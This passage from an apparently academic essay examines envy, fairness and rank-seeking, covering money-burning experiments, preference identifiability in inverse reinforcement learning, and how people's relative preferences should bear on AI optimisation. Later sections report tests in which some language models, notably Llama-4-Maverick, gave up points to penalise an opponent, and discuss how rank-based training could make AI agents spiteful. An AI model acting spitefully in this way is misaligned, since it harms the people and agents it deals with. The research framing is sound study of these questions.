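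So the evidence doesn't support a single figure for *γ*, let alone one precise enough to set a tax. In the simple tax model, Luttmer's estimate would justify a rate of 76 per cent, and Stevenson and Wolfers's result hardly any tax. Most of the disagreement concerns comparisons with large groups, such as a region or a nation. The evidence about coworkers is better, because researchers can change what coworkers know about each other.

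### Telling people what their colleagues earn

In March 2008, the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, put the pay of the state's public employees on a searchable website. In an experiment, Card and colleagues emailed randomly chosen staff at three University of California campuses, mentioning the website and asking whether they knew about it. Three to ten days later, they surveyed everyone at those campuses. About a fifth replied, and the main analysis covers 6,411 people.

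The email changed only what its recipients were likely to know, not anyone's pay or what anyone else could find out about it. This comes close to testing whether Ben is worse off for learning about Ana's pay rise. The share of people who had used the website rose from about 19 per cent to almost 50 per cent. At the Los Angeles campus, 87 per cent of those whom the email prompted to look had checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

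Among staff who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. Staff who earned more than the median reported no significant change. The drop in satisfaction was concentrated among the lowest-paid quarter of staff in each department and type of job, and rank seemed to matter more than the size of the pay gap.

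A loss of a tenth of a standard deviation is small, but it is an average that includes many people who never looked at the website and some who had already seen it. If the email affected only the 28 per cent whom it prompted to look, their loss was about 3.6 times as large, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. Those who looked probably cared more about pay than their colleagues did, so the effect of informing everybody would lie between these two figures.

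The low response rate is a weakness. People who got the email were also less likely to answer the survey, and those who did answer might have been unusually angry. To check this, Card and colleagues sent some staff a similar email about a website that listed only top administrators' pay. That email reduced the response rate by a similar amount, which suggests that people found a second email a nuisance, whatever it was about.

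The experiment also helps to separate envy from hope. Low-paid staff were disappointed to learn what their colleagues earned. If staff saw colleagues' pay mainly as a guide to what they might earn in future, the low-paid should have been pleased and the high-paid disappointed. Some low-paid staff may still have expected a rise but dreaded having to bargain for it. The survey came too soon after the email to show whether the disappointment lasted, but Card and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the lowest-paid quarter later became more likely to leave.

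In 2001, Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so people could look up what their neighbours and colleagues earned. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that this increased the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. For example, a happiness gap of half a point would have grown to about 0.65 points.

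That gap can grow because poorer people become less happy, because richer people become happier, or both. It may also grow without anyone caring about rank for its own sake. In California, the website showed everyone's pay whether or not they got the email, but in Norway, people's own incomes became visible at the same time as everyone else's. Richer people might have become happier because others treated them with more respect, and poorer people might have felt ashamed that others could look up their incomes. So the Norwegian figures probably combine the effects of seeing other people's incomes and having one's own income seen.

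Both studies rely on what people say about their feelings. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) looks at behaviour instead, and reports that professional athletes play worse when they earn less than the average and the gap grows. The effect is stronger among players who are better integrated into their teams. Resentment could explain this, but a club may also offer less money to a player whose form it expects to decline, in which case the lower pay would not be causing the worse play.

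Card and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random who got the email. But their experiment can't show exactly what the low-paid staff minded. They measured satisfaction as the average of three answers, one of which was about whether the respondent's pay was fair in relation to others in the department. A librarian who learns that she earns less than a colleague could change that answer without feeling envy. She might also look for another job because she thinks, perhaps correctly, that the university has cheated her.

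## Whether people want to be ahead, to be treated fairly or to do harm

The librarian who looks for a new job after seeing a colleague's salary may want to earn more than he does, to be paid fairly, or to see him worse off. Harsanyi's argument from goodwill gives a clear reason to disregard her preference only in the last case. If the university has paid her unfairly, anyone who looks for the interest behind a comparison will take her side.

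Economists have tried to separate these motives by letting people pay to destroy each other's money. The destroyed money goes to nobody, so someone who cared only about their own earnings would never pay. Whose money people destroy is a clue to their motive. An envious person should target richer people, and someone who cares about fairness should target people who got their money unfairly. A sadist should be willing to harm anyone, including poorer people.

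### Paying to burn other people's winnings

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, introduced the "money-burning" experiment. At Warwick University in 1998, they put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, people bet as much as they liked of a small allowance, with a one in three chance of winning twice their stake. Two people in each group got a larger allowance and later a cash gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and all four knew this. The favoured two ended up with about £11 each and the others with about £6. Everyone then decided, anonymously and at the same time, how much of the others' money to destroy. Destroying £1 cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p, depending on the session.

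Of the participants, 62.5 per cent burned someone else's money, and the average participant lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings. At a price of 25p, which Zizzo and Oswald had expected to deter nearly everyone, participants were about as likely to burn money as at the lower prices. They burned less, about £3.15 each compared with £5.64, but on average still spent nearly 15 per cent of their own earnings on it.

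Most players who burned other people's money targeted the richest. This fits envy and fairness equally well, because the richest players were nearly always the ones who had been given extra money. To tell the two apart, Zizzo and Oswald compared the burning of this gift with the burning of money won by betting. The poorer players burned the gift much more heavily. Envy alone can't explain this, because a pound makes its owner equally rich wherever it came from. But the betting winnings were also luck, so if players thought them more deserved, it can only be because the winner had taken a risk to get them. The gift also singled out two players, and the others may have resented them as a favoured group.

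Some people burned others' money when they were already ahead. About 15 per cent of the burners in the favoured group destroyed at least as much of the poorer players' money as of the other favoured player's. Sadism, pride or anger at losses they expected others to cause can explain this, but envy that stops once a person is ahead can't. The richest player in one group wrote that he burned the others' money because he knew he "was going to be fried by the other players". This did nothing to protect his own money, since everyone decided at the same time.

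In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed this motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen person's decisions, so anyone whose decisions counted had nothing to fear from the others. Almost half of the participants still burned other players' money, and about three in four destroyed at least as much of richer players' money as of poorer players'.

Other experiments support the idea that people burn others' money in response to unfairness. Zizzo (2000), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, varied who was rich separately from how they had become rich, and found more hostility when the advantage was unfair. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, describe an experiment by Grosch and Rau in which everybody worked, but a discriminatory rule left some people unpaid however well they had done. They destroyed more of a paid coworker's money than unpaid workers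 did when pay depended on performance or was arbitrary. The coworker hadn't made the rule, so the burning looks more like a protest against the rule than a punishment of the coworker.

Some evidence points the other way. In a study of Bolivian dairy farmers, 55 per cent burned other farmers' money, and the more productive farmers were more likely to be victims. Jeon and Mago link this to doubts about whether the income differences were fair, but the pattern looks at least as much like envy.

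Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 51 studies of money burning and similar games, with about 16,800 participants. People burned about 9 percentage points less often when the procedure for distributing income was fair. But people at an arbitrary disadvantage didn't reliably burn more than people in groups with no inequality. This counts against the view that envy drives most burning, though comparisons between these studies are weak evidence because the studies differ in many other ways.

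### Burning with nothing to put right

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove every respectable reason for destroying someone else's money. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to fill in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. In each round, each student got one, two or three questionnaires at random. After each round, both members of an anonymous pair could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's pay at no cost to themselves. In the open version, each could see what the other had done. In the hidden version, up to €1.60 was also destroyed at random, so victims usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner had caused.

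Students destroyed something in 8.5 per cent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 per cent in the hidden one. The amount they destroyed didn't depend significantly on what they had just earned. A student with three questionnaires knew that his partner couldn't have earned more in that round, though he might still have been behind over the whole session. So people seem to destroy even when they are ahead, which sadism predicts but one-sided envy does not.

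Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the burning to a pleasure in being nasty, but accept that other explanations are possible. Pride explains it almost as well. Since burning was free, even a little malice, pride or curiosity would be enough to prompt it, so the 39.4 per cent burning rate doesn't show how much people wanted to burn.

In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann 2009), players could give up one unit of money to burn five of another player's. They played only once, so victims couldn't retaliate. According to Jeon and Mago, 10 per cent burned when the victim would know who was responsible, and 25.8 per cent when chance might have destroyed the money anyway. Burning should appeal less to a sadist in the second case, because he may be paying to destroy money that would have vanished regardless. More people burned in that case, so guilt or shame presumably restrains many of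 them when the blame is clearly theirs.

Fear is also a motive for burning money. In the version with random destruction, 56.3 per cent of those who burned their partner's money expected their partner to burn theirs. Roughly 11 per cent of all participants burned money without expecting an attack, though the true share may be higher because some burners may have claimed to expect one as an excuse.

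A better test gives only one person the power to destroy. In Abbink and de Haan's game, a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and ability to strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players could strike, but zero when only one could. In a simpler version by Simunovic and colleagues, the rates were about 50 per cent when both could strike and 4 per cent when only one could. Attacking protects the attacker when the partner can also strike, so fear is a sensible reason to do it.

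Other one-sided experiments have found more destruction. Kessler and colleagues reported a rate of 15.5 per cent. In an online experiment by Jeon, Mago and Chowdhury, about 11 per cent of American participants reduced a stranger's income when they knew nothing about him and had nothing to fear from him. Doing so cost them nothing, which may partly explain why they did it.

### Choosing how to divide money

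Burning experiments mostly let people do harm, while other experiments also let them help. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin asked people to choose between different divisions of money. In some cases, a participant got the same amount either way and decided only whether someone else would get more than she did. Envy, inequity aversion and sadism would all lead her to choose the smaller amount for the other person. Charness and Rabin concluded that people cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences. People also became less willing to make sacrifices for those who had been unwilling to make any themselves.

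Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had 174 Swiss university students choose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money with another person. They then grouped the students by their pattern of choices, without defining the types in advance, and found that three types fitted the data best. The table shows how much the average member of each type would pay to change the other person's payoff by $1.

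| Type | Share of students | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents to add $1 | 19 cents to add $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents to add $1 | 7 cents to add $1 |
| Behindness averse | About 10% | No significant amount | 78 cents to remove $1 |

None of the three types was purely selfish, and none would pay to harm someone who was already behind. The behindness-averse students were envious but not proud or sadistic. A few students could still be sadists, since three types can't describe everyone exactly. The estimates also failed to predict some behaviour in later games. They implied that behindness-averse students would never repay a stranger's trust at their own expense, but these students did so when it cost them only a moderate amount.

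Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles that used Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The mean of *α*, the dislike of being behind, was 0.467, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.302 to 0.642. The mean of *β*, the dislike of being ahead, was 0.331. Someone with these mean values would pay up to 32 cents to reduce a richer person's money by a dollar, and up to 49 cents to give a poorer person a dollar.

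This average person may resemble almost no one. If we fit the same formula to the Swiss students' choices, the behindness-averse tenth have an *α* of about 3.5, while the two altruistic types have values slightly below zero. The average is about 0.26, which looks like mild envy, yet nine in ten students would pay to raise a richer person's income. A government or machine that assumed everyone had the average preference would be wrong about nearly all of them.

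Students may also be unusual. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, about two thirds of whom disliked both being behind and being ahead. Such people would object to Ana earning more than Ben whether they were Ana or Ben. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) found that people who showed stronger preferences for equality in a game with random incomes were also more willing to punish free riders in another game. This may reflect a general concern for fairness, but it could also reflect envy, because free riders end up richer than those who contribute.

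### Avoiding last place

Someone who dislikes gaps in income may not care about the order itself. In *"Last-Place Aversion"* (2014), the economist Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues tested whether people care about order. They ranked participants at random, with a dollar between neighbouring ranks. Each participant then had to give $2 to either the person just above or the person just below.

Suppose Carla has $1, Alice has $2 and Bob has $3, and Alice decides which of the other two gets an extra $2. If she chooses Carla, Carla and Bob both have $3 and Alice is last. If she chooses Bob, he has $5 and Alice is still ahead of Carla. Envy should lead her to choose Carla, because she would then be behind the others by a total of $2 instead of $3. Inequity aversion also favours Carla. A general wish to harm others gives her no clear reason to choose Bob, because somebody gains $2 either way. Only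 a concern for her place in the order clearly favours Bob.

Participants in second-to-last place were the most likely to give to the person above them. In another experiment, people took gambles that might lift them out of last place but rejected similar gambles when they ranked higher. These results suggest that people care about rank, particularly near the bottom, but don't show whether they dislike last place itself or the embarrassment they associate with it. Kuziemko and colleagues also found that Americans earning just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it. They may have feared joining the lowest-paid group or losing their jobs.

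### Small stakes, students and the wish to do something

Most of these experiments involve a few pounds or euros. Jeon and Mago report that destruction is slightly lower with real money than with imaginary money, but follows the same pattern. This makes it less likely that participants are only pretending to be nasty, but it doesn't show that someone who destroys £3 of a stranger's winnings would do more serious harm, such as ruining a colleague's career.

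Student samples probably don't exaggerate the amount of burning. Across the 95 studies that Karakostas and colleagues analysed, which included other kinds of destructive game, people destroyed money about 15 percentage points more often in field experiments than in laboratories. Published studies reported no more destruction than unpublished ones, and if anything reported less.

A more serious worry is that participants burn money because the experiment offers them little else to do. Zizzo and Oswald used the neutral word "eliminate", but they also urged people to practise for at least ten minutes on a screen designed for eliminating money. In some sessions, they reminded participants that they couldn't gain by eliminating money. Among people who seemed to understand the experiment, 58 per cent burned money with the reminder and 67 per cent without it. Misunderstanding may therefore explain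 some of the burning, but not most of it. Abbink and Sadrieh tried to give participants more to do by surrounding the decision with a longer task, but participants still destroyed a lot in the hidden version.

Boredom also seems to be one reason people destroy money. In an experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, giving people another activity alongside the burning game reduced destruction. A desire to please the experimenter is a less convincing explanation. In rural Namibia, 15.8 per cent of participants destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter in person, compared with 29.8 per cent when they didn't have to but the experimenter could still identify them. People who thought the experimenter wanted them to destroy money should have been happier to admit it.

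### How common each motive is

The table gives rough ranges for each motive. They overlap, because the same person can be envious, care about fairness and want to win.

| Motive | Rough share of people | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm for its own sake | 0 to 15% | Includes some pride, boredom and curiosity |
| Strong envy without pride | About 10% | Comes from Swiss students |
| Dislike of inequality in either direction | Up to about two thirds | No separate type appeared among the Swiss students |
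| Resentment of unfair advantages | Perhaps up to half | Burning of gifts also includes envy |
| Rank for its own sake | Unknown | Experiments rarely separate it from the size of the gap |

The range for harm comes from experiments in which only one person could destroy money. It would be higher if it included every student who burned money in Abbink and Sadrieh's hidden version, but those students could also have acted out of fear of their partners. The figure for unfair advantages is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because almost half of the participants in *Fear the Evil Eye* burned money, and that share includes people who did so for other reasons.

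The setting can change these shares severalfold. Jeon and Mago report that destruction rose from about 4 to 13 per cent when people decided in groups, where responsibility was harder to assign. Among Namibian herders, 40 per cent destroyed money in areas with poor grazing and 23.3 per cent in areas with better grazing. In an experiment Jeon and Mago ran with Chowdhury, learning a stranger's politics made both Republicans and Democrats more destructive, while inequality mainly affected Republicans' decisions. When Müller and colleagues described the money as the group's common property, almost nobody destroyed it.

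## What a machine can learn about relative preferences from behaviour

A machine that learns from everyday behaviour has to use whatever choices people happen to face, and several motives, such as envy, fear and a sense of fairness, would often lead to the same choice. An economist can design an experiment in which these motives lead to different choices.

The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the machine learns to act so that it scores well. In the inverse version, the machine infers from someone's behaviour a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the two reasons Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for this in 2000: it might help explain how people and animals learn, and it could give a machine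 a goal to pursue. Knowing what a driver is trying to achieve, for example, is more useful on an unfamiliar road than a record of how she steered on familiar ones.

The machine also has to allow for people's mistakes. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. Russell points out that a machine should conclude only that he couldn't work out the right move, not that he wanted to lose.

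In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction. The person can also act to teach the machine, but the machine still has to interpret the person's actions.

### Two Alices who make the same choices

On page 231 of *Human Compatible*, Russell warns that an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but envies him is hard to tell from an Alice who cares only a little and feels no envy. Under his formula, which combines her care, envy and pride, a machine could not tell the two apart however many choices it observed.

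Suppose an option changes Alice's well-being by *a* and Bob's by *b*. She accepts it if

(1 + *E* + *P*) · *a* + (*C* − *E* − *P*) · *b* > 0.

Since 1 + *E* + *P* is positive, dividing by it doesn't change which options she accepts. She therefore accepts if

*a* + *k* · *b* > 0, where *k* = (*C* − *E* − *P*)/(1 + *E* + *P*).

Her care, envy and pride affect her choices only through *k*, so two Alices with the same *k* accept exactly the same offers. Offering them gambles doesn't tell them apart either, because one Alice's utility is the other's multiplied by a constant. Rearranging gives *C* = *k* + (1 + *k*)(*E* + *P*), so many different Alices share each value of *k*. The table shows three for whom *k* is one third. The last two columns give the smallest gain to Bob for which Alice would give up one unit of her own well-being.

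| *C* | *E* + *P* | *k* | Bob's gain, as she is | Bob's gain, with envy and pride deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |

A machine that only has to predict or copy Alice can use any row. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, for imitation in general, the inferred preferences needn't be the true ones as long as they help the machine imitate. The choice of row matters if somebody wants the machine to ignore envy, as Harsanyi would. If the machine could take one unit of well-being from Alice to give Bob two, it should do so for the second and third Alices but not for the first.

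Inconsistent choices don't distinguish the two Alices either. People tend to make fewer mistakes when more utility is at stake, and the second Alice's utilities are 1.2 times as large as the first's, so she should choose more consistently. But the first Alice would be just as consistent if she were 1.2 times as careful. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fixes the total of the weights in its utility formula because the formula's scale couldn't otherwise be separated from the precision of the choices.

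Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, address the related problem of separating an agent's own tastes from its concern for others. A cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague may enjoy passing onions or may want the colleague to succeed. Watching her work with different colleagues helps, because her own tastes stay the same while the people she might help or hinder change. In randomly generated games with simulated agents, the best method's error in estimating how much agents cared about each other was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from only one. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

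Separating an agent's own goals from its attitude to others matters in practice. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that a machine that confuses the two can end up working against the agent it is supposed to help. But they estimate a single net weight on other agents' rewards, which is the same quantity as *k*. Observing Alice with more people would improve the estimate of *k*, but it would not reveal how much care and how much envy *k* combines.

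### Evidence that could tell them apart

Alice's choices are more informative if she feels envy only when she is behind and pride only when she is ahead. The machine can then measure *k* in both positions:

- when she is behind, *k* = (*C* − *E*)/(1 + *E*)
- when she is ahead, *k* = (*C* − *P*)/(1 + *P*)

Suppose *k* is 0.2 when she is behind and 0.5 when she is ahead. Her envy must then be stronger than her pride, but two measurements can't determine all three unknowns. She could have a *C* of 0.5, an *E* of 0.25 and a *P* of 0, or a *C* of 0.8, an *E* of 0.5 and a *P* of 0.2. Since *P* can't be negative, *C* is at least 0.5 and *E* at least 0.25.

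*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) splits Fehr and Schmidt's formula into the same two cases. Two measurements are enough for this formula only because it has no separate term for caring. Generosity from someone who is ahead counts as guilt in the formula, even if she is simply fond of the other person. People may learn about each other similarly. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), participants learned from a "Teacher's" feedback which unequal offers to punish. A model that kept separate estimates of the Teacher's envy and guilt reproduced how they learned.

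Choices with hidden outcomes could reveal more. Suppose Alice can pay to help Bob but will never see the result. If her envy and pride depend on seeing how he is doing, only her care for him affects this choice. The Alice with a *C* of 0.6 would then give up one unit for any gain to Bob above 1.67, but would want a gain of more than 3 if she were going to see the result. The Alice without envy would want more than 3 in both cases. Choices alone would then distinguish the two, assuming that what Alice doesn't see can't make her envious. That assumption may fail, because she knows she has paid and may picture Bob enjoying the money. Some people also help partly for the pleasure of seeing the result, so they would give less when it is hidden, for a reason other than envy.

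The machine could also ask Alice for her reasons, but she may not know them. Macé and colleagues quote a review of research on revenge, which reports that people asked to justify revenge say they want to deter future harm. But when they set a punishment, they pay more attention to whether it matches the original wrong than to whether it will deter anyone, and they take revenge even on people they know they won't meet again. Alice might likewise sincerely say that she objects to Bob's salary because it is unfair, even if that isn't her real reason.

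Emotional reactions are harder to fake. In one of Russell's examples, a woman loses her temper when a child won't do her homework, and her anger shows how much she wants the child to do well. He adds that if she slapped the child, a machine should normally put this down to frustration and poor self-control, not sadism. Similarly, an Alice with strong care and strong envy should be more upset than the other Alice when Bob falls ill, and less pleased when he is promoted. But people learn to hide envy, and a machine can't tell from a forced smile whether *E* is 0.2 or 0.5. Russell also notes that machines can't imagine themselves in someone's place to find out what they would feel.

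### What happens if a machine overlooks comparison

A machine that ignores relative preferences can make a larger mistake. In the earlier model of a consumption race, everyone works for 2 units of consumption, although they would all be better off stopping at 1. Suppose a machine sees people consuming 2 and assumes their utility is *A* ln *c* − *l*²/2, where *c* is consumption, *l* is labour and *A* is how much they like consumption. Someone with this utility works until *A*/*c* = *c*, so *A* = *c*² = 4.

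The machine infers that consumption is worth 4 ln *c* to people, when it is worth ln *c* plus whatever they gain by being ahead. If everyone's consumption doubled without extra work, nobody would get ahead, and each person would gain ln 2, or 0.69. The machine predicts a gain of 4 ln 2, or 2.77, which is four times the actual gain.

More data about what people buy and how long they work could make this worse. If wages varied, the machine would learn that 4 ln *c* predicts people's choices badly and ln *c* + 1.5*c* predicts them perfectly. The second formula matches the true one except that it omits the loss each person suffers from other people's consumption. This loss is the same whatever she does, so it never affects her choice.

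| | Everyone's consumption doubles with no extra work | Everyone halves both work and consumption |
|---|---|---|
| True change in each person's utility | +0.69 | +0.81 |
| Predicted with 4 ln *c* | +2.77 | −1.27 |
| Predicted with ln *c* + 1.5*c* | +3.69 | −0.69 |

Both predictions in the last column have the wrong sign. A machine that used either formula would advise people to keep working as they do now, because it would treat their competition for relative position as a desire for the goods themselves.

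To learn how much people lose when others consume more, the machine needs evidence from situations in which other people's consumption changes. Solnick and Hemenway asked people to choose between imaginary worlds, and Luttmer compared people's happiness with their neighbours' earnings. Both sources have weaknesses, but they contain information that even a perfect record of everyone's shopping would lack.

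### What ratings of answers record

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of answers. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these picks by giving each answer a score, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. They usually assume that the chance of a rater picking an answer depends only on the difference between the two scores.

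Each rating records which of two answers the rater liked better. It can reflect other people's interests if the rater thinks of them, as when a rater marks down an email that humiliates a colleague. But the rater rarely finds out what happened to the colleague. The rating also doesn't show how much of the verdict came from kindness, envy or the developer's instructions.

Ratings also miss what happens when everybody gets the same help. Suppose a rater compares two covering letters for a job application and picks the more impressive one. If every applicant uses the model, all the letters improve and the same person probably gets the job. Each applicant loses something because the others' letters are better, but she loses it whichever of the two letters she sends. The difference between the two scores therefore does not reflect this loss, just as the worker's choice does not reflect average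 consumption. More ratings of the same kind would not help, but asking raters whether they would want every applicant to have the letter might.

### Tests of envy and fairness in language models

Language models learn from text written by people who boast, envy each other and complain about unfairness, so they might make envious choices too. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) tested eight models by having each divide points between itself and another model. In one version, a model could take 5 points and give the other 7, or take 4 and give the other 2. The second option gives it one point less but puts it 2 points ahead instead of 2 behind. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player would choose this option only if its *α* exceeds its *β* by more than 0.5. Nunnari and Pozzi's average values for humans differ by only 0.14.

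Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose 4 and 2 every time, and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B reliably chose the same option. Claude's explanation was that both models would gain points, though it also included its own modest advantage. Mistral's responses referred to fairness. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral as consistently cooperative but say that the other two models' choices maximised relative advantage. The choice alone can't justify both descriptions. Llama-4-Maverick's behaviour was easier to interpret because it sometimes accepted a loss to impose a heavy penalty on its opponent.

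The models also rated how envious they would be if another model outperformed them. Their average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a seven-point scale, and GPT-5-mini's were the highest. But these ratings may imitate what a person would say, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may report emotions they don't have. The instructions for the points game also described a 100-point evaluation, so a model may have tried to get ahead because the instructions seemed to make that the task.

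In other tests, language models show little concern about inequality. In one problem in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), 32.6 per cent of people chose the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. The models mostly chose the division with the largest total, even when the gaps were much wider.

Abels and colleagues tested three newer models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, and estimated how much weight each put on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs and the environment. All three put close to zero weight on the gap. In simple choice tests, they valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in games of up to five rounds they gave it almost no weight, so the choice tests predicted their play poorly.

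The formula that Abels and colleagues used might miss envy and pride, because it treats being ahead and being behind as the same gap and doesn't allow the weight on the partner's payoff to fall below zero. An estimate near zero could come from a model that is indifferent to its partner or from one that would give up some of its own payoff to hold its partner back. Instructions also had a large effect. When a prompt told the models to care only about widening or narrowing the gap, the estimated weights in the games were −0.988 and 0.982, where −1 and 1 would be perfect obedience. So even a model with no such preference of its own can act on one for a user who asks it to.

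*Outraged AI* (2025) found that GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished unfair divisions more often than people did and were less affected by the cost of punishing. People punished more as a division became more unfair, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates Gemma's *α* (aversion to being behind) at about 0.454 and its *β* (aversion to being ahead) at about 0.542. People usually have a higher *α* than *β*. The paper calls Gemma's *α* much lower than human values, but it is close to Nunnari and Pozzi's average of 0.467. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Gemma's acceptance of any positive offer, since a player who accepts $1 out of $10 has an *α* of at most 0.125 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

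Generous offers can also be misleading, because a player may make them to avoid rejection. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division, and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that language models sometimes make very generous offers in this game. BFI's summary of the study, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), puts these offers at considerably more than half. The models' reasoning suggested that they were worried about rejection. One way to check is to compare offers in the ultimatum game with those in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made this comparison for ten models, and only five offered more when the other player could refuse.

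Researchers have also started to look for envy inside models. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on two conditions that provoke envy in people: the other person is superior, and the comparison matters to one's self-image. But a model needs some representation of envy to write a convincing envious character, so finding one wouldn't show that the model acts on it.

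### Whether training could make an AI spiteful

Macé and colleagues wrote their report on spite for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. One possible cause of spite is choosing AI systems by relative performance. Suppose an agent has 50 points and its rival has 52, and the agent can give up 1 point to reduce the rival's score by 10. Doing so lowers the agent's reward if developers reward agents for their own points, but it helps the agent if they keep only the winner, because the agent then leads by 49 to 42. An agent rewarded for the difference between the two scores has a *k* of −1. Alice's *k* would approach that value only if her envy and pride grew without limit.

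In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld finds the same problem in tournaments. He suggests that organisers split the players into two groups, have each player face only members of the other group, and rank players only within their own group. Nobody can then improve their rank by hurting an opponent. But each player meets only about half as many opponents, so the scores measure skill less reliably.

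Human feedback is another possible cause. If a system learns to imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, the simplest thing for it to learn may be a wish to retaliate. Macé and colleagues add that negotiators often overestimate how much the other side's gain is their own loss, and that a system could learn this habit too. The example of the two Alices suggests a further risk, which is that a system that sees envious people pay to narrow a gap could learn a general negative weight on other people's welfare. That weight might fit the envious people's choices about money, but it would also apply to other people's health.

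Russell argues that a well-designed machine can learn what sadists want without behaving sadistically. That is right for a machine that treats behaviour as evidence about preferences, but it is less reassuring about systems that developers train to imitate people or to win their approval.

Training can also leave a harmful tendency uncorrected. Macé and colleagues describe agents that cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. If nobody betrays anyone during training, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never makes it milder. Their suggested remedies include rewarding absolute performance, replacing some zero-sum games and filtering human feedback. They would keep some willingness to punish, because some punishment deters bad behaviour, but they admit that useful punishment is hard to tell from spite.

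This is still mainly an argument about incentives. The 2023 report by Macé and colleagues includes no training experiment and lists concrete tests for spite as future work. Oesterheld doesn't report an experiment either, and he guesses that the problem is small in simple tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt each other at little loss to themselves. The studies of language models compare finished models, so they can't show whether competitive training caused Llama-4-Maverick's behaviour. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same games, rewarding some for their score and others for their rank. Researchers would then give all the copies a new task in which they gained nothing from another agent's failure, and see whether those trained on rank were more willing to give up some of their own reward to cause it.

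## What an AI system should optimise for when people care about rank

Even an AI system that knew exactly how much each person cares about rank would need a rule for acting on that knowledge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and rejects the usual rule, which is that a system serving many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists relative preferences and positional goods among the unsolved problems with doing this.

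### Who gains when a machine adds up preferences

Say that person *j* has well-being *w_j*, and that the average in the population is *w̄*. She gains *s_j* for each unit by which she is above the average, and loses the same amount for each unit by which she is below it:

*U_j* = *w_j* + *s_j*(*w_j* − *w̄*).

If her well-being rises by one unit, her utility rises by 1 + *s_j*, ignoring her own small effect on the average. But the average also rises slightly, which lowers everyone's standing. In a population of *n* people it rises by 1/*n*, so each person *i* loses *s_i*/*n*, and together they lose the average of everyone's *s*, written *s̄*. In the total, her well-being therefore has a weight of

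1 + *s_j* − *s̄*.

If everyone cares equally about standing, all the weights are 1 and the comparisons cancel. Otherwise the machine favours people who care more than average, at the expense of those who care less. If one person in a hundred has an *s* of 1 and the rest have 0, that person's well-being has a weight of 1.99 and everyone else's has 0.99.

A weight can be negative. If the average *s* is 1.2, someone who never compares herself with others has a weight of −0.2. The AI system would then make her worse off even if none of what she lost went to anyone else, because the others would enjoy being further ahead of her.

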